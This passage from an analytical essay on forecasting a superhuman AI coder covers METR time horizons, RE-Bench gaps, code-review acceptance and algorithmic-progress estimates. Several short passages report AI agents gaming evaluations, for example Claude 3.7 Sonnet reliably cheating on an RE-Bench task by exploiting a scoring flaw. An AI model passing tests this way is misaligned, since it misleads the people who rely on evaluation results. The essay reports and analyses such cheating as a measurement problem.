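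Part of the disagreement is about the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, so the shape of a growth curve depends on the measure. If two-month tasks are only slightly harder than one-month tasks, steady improvement in the underlying ability will look superexponential on a plot of task length.

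In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR's method assumes. Difficulty therefore rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

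This weakens the case for superexponential growth in two ways. GPT-4's 50% horizon was four minutes, so some of the fast growth after 2023 may have come from progress through a range of task lengths that was easy to cross and that models have now passed. And if long projects need few additional skills, difficulty should level off as tasks get longer, but Fithian found no levelling above 30 minutes. The tasks may be too short to show it, since Lifland and Jurkovic's argument is mostly about tasks that take weeks or months.

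### Where the measurements run out

A 50% horizon is easiest to estimate when a model passes many tasks and fails many others. By 2026 the best models were passing most of METR's tasks, so their estimated horizons depended on a few long ones. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5's horizon an upper limit of more than 20 hours and said this was probably noise from limited data. METR (2026) reported in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

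A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the forecast by only five or six weeks. But the cut mainly affects recent models, so it also makes the trend slightly less steep, and that error grows with every doubling the forecaster adds.

Cheating can have a larger effect. An agent sometimes passes an automatic test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Lifland and Jurkovic excluded one RE-Bench task from their analysis because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, and METR had not found a way to prompt the model to attempt it honestly.

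Suppose a model tries ten 16-hour tasks and passes six, two of them by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if those two count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. On the fitted curve with *β* equal to 1, the 50% horizon is 24 hours in the first case and about 11 in the second. This choice moves the forecast by nearly five months, and neither option is clearly right, because the model did not do the work on those two tasks but might have been able to.

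Longer tasks would help, and METR's November update added some. But timing skilled people on month-long tasks is slow and expensive. The original study needed more than 2,500 hours of human attempts, and its longest tasks took only about 30 hours. Newsroom America describes the new tasks as ones that METR *estimated* would take people far longer, so METR probably relied more on judgement to set the lengths than it did before.

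### When the trend reaches a week, a month and a year

In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would reach a horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued. They chose a month partly because new employees take about that long to learn how a company works and start being useful.

Malo and colleagues extrapolated the newer data to four task lengths: a workday of eight hours, a work-week of 40, a work-month of 167 and a work-year of 2,000. They fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the 50% and 80% horizons, once with models since 2019 and once with models since 2023. To get a range of dates, they ran 10,000 bootstrap repetitions, each time resampling the models with replacement, refitting the line and recording when it crossed each length. They then took the middle 90% of the dates.

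With a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon takes about ten months to grow from a workday to a work-week, nine more to reach a work-month and another fifteen to reach a work-year. If the April 2026 model's 50% horizon of 17.4 hours is correct and on the trend, the 50% horizon will reach a work-week around September 2026, a work-month in June 2027 and a work-year in September 2028. Starting from the same model's 3.1 hours, the 80% horizon would reach those lengths in August 2027, April 2028 and August 2029. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore delays each milestone by about eleven months.

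The bootstrap measures how much the dates depend on which models are in the sample. It doesn't cover errors from METR's choice of tasks, or the possibility that the trend will speed up or slow down. Malo and colleagues acknowledge the problem with task choice, and present the dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast that companies will stop buying software. For someone forecasting a superhuman coder, the ranges are too narrow, and they don't settle which of the four task lengths matters.

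### How long a horizon is enough?

Nobody has a good way to derive the task length required for superhuman coding. Lifland's 80% range was one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's was 16 hours to two work-years. If task length doubles every 4.5 months, AI systems would reach the two ends of Lifland's range more than five years apart. This one guess therefore adds about as much uncertainty to the date as many complete forecasts include from all sources.

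Lifland first estimated that an AI system would need a time horizon of six months on real tasks, compared with the best humans working under strong incentives. He then raised this to ten years to allow for METR's tasks being easier for AI than real work of the same length, and for its human testers being slower than a company's best engineers. Since the ten years already include an allowance for the gap between benchmarks and real engineering, adding the whole gap again would count part of it twice.

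The same reasoning applies to the starting point. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that AI completes real research tasks with 80% success only up to about nine minutes long at Google and, after he adjusts for flawed tasks and tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. These figures are far below the benchmark horizons, but they should be compared with Lifland's six months of real work, or about 1,000 hours. Going from 16 minutes to 1,000 hours takes 11.9 doublings, slightly fewer than the 12.7 needed to go from 3 hours 6 minutes to ten years on METR's scale.

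So a low horizon on real work adds little delay to the forecast by itself, if the forecaster measures both the starting and target horizons on real work. Slow growth in that horizon would add much more. If it doubled every eight months instead of every four, those 11.9 doublings would take nearly eight years. Naam sees such slow growth in OpenAI's data, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

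## Adding the time from benchmark success to real engineering work

Lifland uses one number, a required time horizon of ten years, to account for every difference between METR's tasks and a company's own work. Lifland and Jurkovic's second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, estimates those differences separately. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench and adds the months AI would then need to master each part of a real engineering job that RE-Bench leaves out.

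### When AI saturates RE-Bench

The seven RE-Bench tasks include speeding up low-level chip code and fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Each task comes with working code and an automatic score, which is 0 for the starting code and 1 for a reference solution by human experts. The median human score is 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight.

Lifland and Jurkovic count the benchmark as saturated when an AI system averages a score of 1.5, which is about what they think the best human could achieve in eight hours per task. The AI may make many attempts and keep the best-scoring one, but it must not cost more than a person would. They leave out the task on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated and another that an AI could pass by luck if it tried often enough.

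To get a date, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the best score over time:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the highest possible score, *k* the steepness of the curve and t₀ the date when the score reaches half of L. With L at about 2.0, the curve reaches 1.5 in 2026. This L is higher than the forecasters' own estimate of the highest achievable score, which is 1.67 averaged over all seven tasks. A lower L delays saturation, because the curve flattens as it approaches L.

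The next year's scores roughly followed the curve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 at the end of 2025. The median forecast in a survey of 421 people had been 1.1. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* acknowledges that Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen had predicted faster progress. A curve through the two year-end scores reaches 1.5 around October 2026 if the ceiling is 2.0, and in early 2027 if it is 1.67.

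Two scores are limited evidence, and the later one comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates from METR's runs, in which Gemini 3 Pro passed 35% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. A pass requires only the average human score, so a 97% pass rate does not amount to saturation at a score of 1.5. But with a pass rate that high, forecasters can no longer learn much from RE-Bench about what the best models cannot do.

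### Seven gaps

A system that saturates RE-Bench can do well-defined tasks that take about eight hours, in files of around 500 lines, and can check its score at any time. Lifland and Jurkovic list seven gaps between such a system and a superhuman coder. Each gap ends at a milestone that includes all the earlier ones, so a forecaster can add up the times needed to close the gaps. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. All figures are medians, in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace.

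| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised knowledge | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknowns | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

To cross the first gap, AI must do about a month's work on software of up to 20,000 lines, with clear instructions and tests, and succeed 80% of the time. Lifland estimates progress towards this using the 80% horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. He guesses that this horizon will be between half an hour and 15 hours when AI saturates RE-Bench, and that the milestone requires a horizon of between 8 and 1,000 hours. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are 2.7 and 89 hours,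 which are five doublings apart. Five doublings take 15 months at three months each, the middle of his range for this stage. His simulation, which also lets the doubling time shrink or grow, gives 18 months.

Next, the software grows to more than 500,000 lines, and the AI must change over 20,000 of them. Lifland treats this as a fourfold increase in the amount of code, or two doublings. That would take six months, but he halves it to three because AI would learn to handle more code sooner if nothing else about the tasks became harder.

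In the next step, the AI has no tests and only a vague description of what to build. Lifland guesses that on RE-Bench, losing the chance to make many scored attempts would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He takes that setback to be 5–50% of the full difficulty of work that is very hard to evaluate, but expects AI to have already overcome 50–90% of that difficulty by learning to manage large projects. The midpoints are 4.2 months, 16%, and 22% of the difficulty remaining, which gives 4.2 / 0.16 × 0.22, or about six months.

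Jurkovic reasons similarly. He estimates a gap of 12 to 24 months and expects AI to have covered half of it by then. That leaves 6 to 12 months, but his median is 3 months. He also compared "messier" tasks in METR's data, which are less like a tidy test, with cleaner ones. AI reached the same success rate 7 months later on messy tasks longer than an hour, and 15 months later on shorter messy tasks. He thinks training on easily checked tasks may carry over well to other work, but nearly all the figures he cites suggest a gap longer than 3 months.

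Everyone expected AI to quickly learn to work on several connected projects and to use a company's own tools and methods. A system that can already manage a huge codebase without tests probably has most of the skills needed, and developers can usually fine-tune a model for a particular kind of work in a short time.

### The cost and speed adjustment

At this point in the forecast, the AI may still cost as much as an engineer and work no faster. The next step is for the company to be able to run 30 copies per engineer, each working 30 times faster than an engineer. Lifland used the falling price of AI to estimate how long this would take. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance fell about 50-fold a year in the median case, and on RE-Bench it seemed to fall more like 1,000-fold. A 30-fold drop takes about ten months at the slower rate and six at the faster one.

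In December 2025 he admitted that he should have estimated speed and number of copies instead of speed and cost. A lower price lets the company run more copies but doesn't necessarily make them faster. In his corrected calculation, he treats a thirtyfold gain in speed as equal to 900 times more copies, so the whole step is worth 30 × 900 = 27,000 times more labour. His new estimate is about 9 months using the RE-Bench trend and 22 months using Epoch AI's price data, compared with 6.9 months originally.

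Time-horizon extension adds only four months for the same step because it starts from cheaper systems. The agents in METR's tests were already about five to ten times cheaper than people on average, and about five times faster. RE-Bench saturation, by contrast, allows the AI to cost as much as a person.

### Why the sum of the medians is too low

The medians in the table don't add up to the median total. Redwood Research explains that its own forecasts have the same problem because delays are usually skewed, with a small chance of being very long, and these chances accumulate when several delays follow one another.

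Suppose each of two gaps independently takes 2, 3 or 10 months with equal probability. Each gap has a median of 3 months, so the medians add up to 6. But the nine equally likely totals are 4, 5, 5, 6, 12, 12, 13, 13 and 20 months, so the median total is 12. One 10-month gap is enough to bring the total to at least 12 months, and the chance of at least one is five in nine.

Lifland and Jurkovic's distributions are skewed in this way. For example, Lifland's 80% range for missing feedback runs from 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of six. They also assume a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, so if one takes a long time to close, the others probably will too. This makes the median total higher than the sum of the medians, but by less than if the gaps were independent. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, the two would be equal.

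If the benchmark is saturated in mid-2026, adding the gaps alone would put a superhuman coder in early 2029 for Jurkovic, around the end of 2029 for Lifland and in the second half of 2032 for FutureSearch. The full simulation also shortens the gaps as AI begins to help with research. Its April 2025 median dates were 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and January 2032 for FutureSearch.

### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

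FutureSearch's total is 32 months longer than Lifland's. It allows 12 more months for missing feedback, nine more for unknowns, eight more for large codebases and seven more for cost and speed, but five fewer for month-long tasks. FutureSearch's forecasters agreed with Lifland about when AI would saturate RE-Bench, so almost all of the difference comes from the time after saturation.

Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch calls feedback the biggest point of disagreement. Developers train AI on work that people or programs can score, and the agents in METR's original RE-Bench study relied heavily on scores, checking them about 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of what the agents achieved came from adjusting settings until the score rose, which they can't do when no score is available.

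Schwarz also argues that if a task takes a person six months, developers can hardly spend much less than six months building an AI that does it, because people would need that long to produce examples or check the results. A company can prepare many examples at once, so this argument supports a minimum of about six months. It supports 18 months only if developers need several rounds of such work one after another. It also depends on AI being unable to learn six-month tasks from shorter ones, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

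Among the unknowns, Schwarz worries most about communication between agents. Even with a clear goal, such as making a piece of chip code faster, a team must decide which approach to try first, divide the work and combine the pieces. The parallel-projects gap may already include part of this difficulty. In Lifland and Jurkovic's document, FutureSearch's written reasons for the unknowns also repeat its reasons for the feedback gap word for word, so its total may count some difficulty twice.

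FutureSearch argues that changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line codebase is a different kind of task from the smaller changes AI has been trained on, so extending a trend in lines of code may not work. Developers might first have to create artificial examples of good changes on that scale. On cost, Schwarz expected prices to fall only about tenfold a year. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months for this step is between Lifland's two corrected figures, so the later forecast has held up better here.

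### Software that is easy to check

By early 2026 AI could do some very long software projects, provided it could easily test the results. Redwood Research reports trying AI on two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. With an hour or two of human guidance at the start and occasional reminders, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One program beat, or came close to beating, a large closed-source product in some respects, but it fell short in others and had bugs and missing features. The code was poor in both projects.

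The AI could write its own tests and keep improving the program until it passed them, so it could usually recover from a bad decision. The same setup did much worse on a hard AI research task, which was to improve something people had already optimised well. It made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. A commenter on Redwood Research's post suggests that the software projects also succeeded because they are easy to split into pieces that workers can do without knowing the whole.

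A more systematic test is MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which AI must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. Each rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the AI has never seen. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take a human engineer weeks to months. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed on the most complex programs.

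Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Opus 4.7 completed one of the tasks in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI estimated that it would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that makes the model 6 to 49 times faster, so it may have met the speed requirement for a superhuman coder on this task. But this is a single success on an unusual kind of job, since engineers seldom have a finished program that shows them the right output for every input. Someone who evidently worked on MirrorCode also conceded, in a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, that MirrorCode did not represent the tasks already in METR's suite as well as hoped.

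As of March 2026, Redwood Research estimated the 50% horizon at between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, though the 90% horizon was much shorter. AI was therefore already well into the first gap, perhaps before it had saturated RE-Bench. A forecaster who adds all 18 months from the table to the saturation date would count some progress that AI had already made as still to come.

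The remaining gaps look larger than Lifland thought. Redwood Research puts AI's time horizon 20 times longer on easily checked tasks than on METR's tasks, and two or three times longer on METR's tasks than on a company's own. Multiplied together, these ratios put easily checked work 40 to 60 times ahead of ordinary company work, or between five and six doublings. At Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5 months per doubling, AI would need 24 to 27 months to catch up. Lifland and Jurkovic's four gaps, for large codebases, feedback, parallel projects and specialised knowledge, cover roughly the same difference. The median estimates for those gaps add up to 12 months for Lifland, 8 for Jurkovic and 34 for FutureSearch. Redwood Research's ratios are rough impressions, but they imply a delay closer to FutureSearch's total.

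### Code that passes its tests but not its review

A program can check whether code works on a set of examples, but an engineering team also needs code that it can understand and build on. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the difference. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scaled the AI results to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

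Even after that correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't properly solve the problem. On average, the share of problems with an acceptable fix was 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score.

The agents had only one attempt, though, while a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The original human fixes averaged only 17 lines, so the study has little bearing on changes to 20,000 lines. It rules out a feedback gap of zero but is compatible with the estimates of both Jurkovic (3 months) and FutureSearch (18 months).

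METR also found signs that the gap was growing. The rate at which maintainers accepted the AI's work rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. This difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. If the gap is growing, adding a fixed number of months to a benchmark date will give too early a forecast, and the error will increase with each further year of benchmark progress.

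*AI 2027* predicted AI's progress on tests more accurately than its practical help with research. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the original model, while AI's speedup of research was behind schedule. That shortfall came mainly from AI Futures Project lowering its estimate of how much AI had helped at the start of 2025, so it is weaker evidence of a gap between tests and practical help than it appears.

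### Guesses in numerical form

An obvious objection to benchmarks-and-gaps is that most of the table is guesswork. Lifland and Jurkovic say they have better data for time horizons and for cost and speed than for the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously. A figure such as 18.3 months implies more precision than anyone has. The written reasoning doesn't always lead to a specific number, as with Jurkovic's estimate of 3 months for missing feedback. Three sets of estimates made with the same method differ by up to three and a half years.

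Leaving out a gap because its size is a guess amounts to setting it to zero. A forecaster who stops at RE-Bench assumes that an AI with top scores on eight-hour exercises could immediately take over a company's code, and the maintainers' reviews alone show that this is wrong. Time-horizon extension includes the same guess, as part of Lifland's ten-year requirement. He gives the gaps method more weight because it makes each assumption explicit, which also makes mistakes such as the one about cost easier to find.

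This justifies including the gaps, but it doesn't make any particular total trustworthy. A long list can also make the total too large, because almost any difficulty sounds as if it should take a few months, and many difficulties overlap. Forecasters should replace guesses with measurements where they exist. Suppose AI had crossed the first gap by March 2026, which is optimistic because the milestone requires 80% success. Redwood Research's ratios then give 24 to 27 months for the next four gaps. The midpoint of Lifland's corrected figures adds 14 months for cost and speed, and his guess for unknowns adds 5.5. The total is 44 to 47 months, so a superhuman coder would arrive between late 2029 and early 2030 if AI progress does not speed up.

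## Measuring algorithmic progress apart from compute

To account for a speedup in AI progress, a forecaster needs to know how fast algorithms have been improving and how much of past progress came from them. This is hard to measure because companies usually adopt better methods and use more compute in the same new model. Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from less than 2x to 60x. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI could keep speeding up its own development and finds that uncertainty about the yearly efficiency gain affects the answer more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

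### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler method is to choose a level of capability and record the least training compute that has reached it at each date. If the first model to get a certain test score took 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later another gets the same score with 2 × 10²⁴, efficiency has improved fivefold. But only a few models fall close to any one level, so a single pair can distort the estimate. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 240 million-fold in a year.

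The other method fits one equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, which is an empirical formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as developers make it larger and train it on more text. They added a term for time:

error = A / (N × e^(gY))^α + B / (D × e^(hY))^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), D the amount of training text and Y the number of years since a starting date. The rates *g* and *h* measure how quickly better methods make a model perform as if it were larger or had trained on more text. The researchers estimate both rates and the constants A, B, α and β from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If better methods doubled the effective size every 24 months and the effective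 amount of text every 12 months, effective compute would double three times in 24 months, or once every eight months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of a little under 3x a year. This estimate covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not later training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some benchmarks, so 3x a year describes progress up to 2023 better than progress since then.

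The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models and found that, among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the equation can't reliably separate the effects of compute and methods. Parker Whitfill, who has made his own estimate of algorithmic progress, argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower for this reason. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

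Ho, Denain and colleagues (December 2025) tried to avoid part of this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by first measuring how compute affects capability when methods stay the same. They used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they compared small and large models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation shared data and methods. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units each time training compute grew by a factor of *e*, about 2.7.

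Among the most capable models, capability rose by 0.297 units a year more than growth in compute could explain. The gain in efficiency was therefore

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6x a year

This result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used for the first number. Llama 2 gives 4x a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the 95% intervals for the three generations together range from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Extra compute added less capability in the Llama 3.1 models, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

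### Catching up and moving the frontier

The highest estimates come from the simpler method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, including their later training. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives 16x a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement of each line gives about 60x. For the following year, it forecasts about 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

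These figures measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. Frontier progress is improvement in what the best models can do with a given amount of compute. Catching up is easier, partly because a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's compute, so the saving looks larger than if they included the larger model's. Distillation alone also doesn't let a company that has already trained the best model train a better one with the same compute.

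In data from late 2022 to early 2025, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold at major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. The improvements shared across the industry were much smaller, at 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5x a year. Over roughly the same period, the training compute of the best-scoring model grew about 5,000-fold, and that growth alone could account for the whole rise in the top score.

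That comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute. The earlier of the two top models was Meta's Llama 2 70B, even though OpenAI had already released the far larger GPT-4. At a more typical rate of 5x a year, compute would have grown only about 25-fold in two years. The low share for algorithms at the frontier and the large savings below it are still consistent, because only developers who are catching up can copy an existing model.

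A superhuman coder would be a frontier system when it first appeared, so forecasters should use the rate of frontier progress to predict when it will arrive. Catch-up progress has more to do with cost. Once an expensive model can do the work, smaller models that match it would help the company run 30 copies for each engineer.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

If efficiency improved 3x a year for about nine years, the total gain would be roughly 20,000-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated a 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023, but warned that they had not observed a gain close to that between any models in their data.

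Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual innovations behind this number. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x over an LSTM, an older type of neural network, but a model with all the improvements at once was only 7.9x more efficient, so some of them evidently overlap. Including other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of dividing text into pieces, and networks that use only some of their parameters for each word raises the total to about 76x, which leaves a gap of nearly 300x unexplained.

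Most of that gap may come from improvements that save more compute as models get larger. The main one is the Transformer, the network design that replaced LSTMs after 2017. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer was about 8x more efficient than the LSTM at a high level of error and 29x more efficient at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. They extended these curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP:

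352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360x

In 2022, the "Chinchilla" correction changed how developers balanced model size against the amount of training text. It, too, saves more compute in larger models. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The evidence for such large gains is indirect. The 2023 models used roughly 100,000 times more compute than the largest LSTM in the experiments, so a small error in the slope of a curve can change the total greatly. An earlier conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930x for the same period, about twice the later figure. The finding that scale matters is better supported than the total, because the two changes still made up most of the logarithmic gain when the researchers varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% in either direction.

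In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, about a ninth of the original's size. Three improvements that help at any scale saved a combined 3.5x. One of these, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing the number of FLOP, so the saving may be even smaller under the usual definition, which counts FLOP. Another improvement, multi-query attention, saves memory in large models but brought no gain in training the small one. Josephson contrasts these results with gains of 10x to 50x from changes that need large-scale compute, above all the Transformer. But he took those larger figures from other studies and tested only one model size himself, so his experiment doesn't show how fast the gains from these changes grow with scale, only that the gains from the first kind of improvement are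 small.

### How much of the progress is better data

None of these experiments varied the training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of the improvement comes from better data. He says that Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3 have practically identical designs, but that Qwen3 performs far better because its developers trained it on large amounts of text written for the kinds of task that benchmarks test. Millidge offers no measurements, but he proposes training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change mattered more.

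In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of public methods and public text datasets from 2019 to 2025, as described in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data improved efficiency 12x over the oldest, while the newest methods improved it 3.7x. Using both together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, which is about a third of what multiplying the two gains would give.

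The balance could be different in large models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from carefully selected text, whereas large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Some improvements in method also matter mainly because they stop large training runs from failing, and experiments with small models don't measure that benefit. On the other hand, Patel and Han did not test text written by paid experts or generated by AI, two of the main kinds of data Millidge had in mind.

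Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a rougher calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Training a small model called nanochat to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests now costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning methods, 2.5x from software tuned to the hardware and 8x from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9x a year. This figure and Patel and Han's are both well below the 3x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found, as expected if some gains appear only in larger models.

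A large role for data affects how long the rate of algorithmic progress can last, but not the rate itself, because algorithmic progress includes better data. Nearly all the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. AI companies can also buy new expert data, but they already spend billions of dollars a year on it.

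### Calculating the algorithmic share

A forecaster can calculate the algorithmic share from two growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year and training compute by a factor *c*, then

algorithmic share = log a / (log a + log c)

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year. If algorithms contribute another 3x a year, their share of the combined growth, measured in natural logs, is 1.10 / (1.10 + 1.61), or 41%. The table shows how this share varies with the two rates.

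| Algorithmic growth per year | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | 5x | 29% |
| 3x | 5x | 41% |
| 6x | 5x | 53% |
| 5x | 2.6x | 63% |

*AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms, which would be exactly right if algorithmic efficiency and compute both grew 5x a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year and that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 of those units with no extra compute, which gives some support to a slightly higher share of 55%. Their range for the algorithmic contribution is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%. Both 50% and 55% are therefore reasonable assumptions, and the difference between them is tiny compared with the uncertainty in each.

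Algorithms account for a high share of progress in the last row of the table because compute grows slowly there. If compute growth fell from 5x to 2.6x a year and algorithms kept improving 5x a year, their share would rise from 50% to 63% while overall progress slowed. A rise in the share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that algorithms are improving faster.

The two growth rates also have to describe the same models. Combining MIRI's 16x with 5x growth in compute gives 63%, but the 16x is for models that are catching up and the 5x is for the largest models. Double counting is another risk. Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips and sees its use of their capacity fall from 60% to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company reports that recovery as a 1.5x algorithmic gain and a forecaster also counts the full capacity of the new chips, the forecaster counts the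 same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that something like this inflates Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of about 4x a year.

### Why no split is clean

A more basic problem with scale dependence is that the contributions of algorithms and compute aren't separate. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by 2x at today's scale and would cut it by 20x for a model trained with a thousand times more compute. A company that adopts the method and then trains the larger model gets the full 20x. The usual calculation counts all of it as algorithmic progress, even though the last factor of 10 appeared only when the company added compute, possibly years after anyone had improved the method. Counting that factor of 10 as a benefit of compute would be just as reasonable.

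Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* shows how much this choice can matter, using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold (about 3.5x a year) if the calculation follows the actual growth in compute, but only 155-fold (about 1.9x a year) if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. With compute growing 5x a year, the algorithmic share of progress is 44% in the first case and 29% in the second. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so later methods contributed even less at that scale.

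The rate can also depend on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs of equal compute grows by about 63% a year, but in the same period their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x, a growth rate of zero. The zero rate may be too low, because Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage over ordinary Transformers grows with scale, reaching 7x in one and 20x in the other.

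Shapley values, a technique from game theory, offer one way to divide a joint gain: they average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used them to attribute 5–40% of the improvement in pre-training performance to algorithms and 60–95% to greater scale. This method divides the credit consistently, but it doesn't predict what would happen if algorithmic progress or growth in scale stopped.

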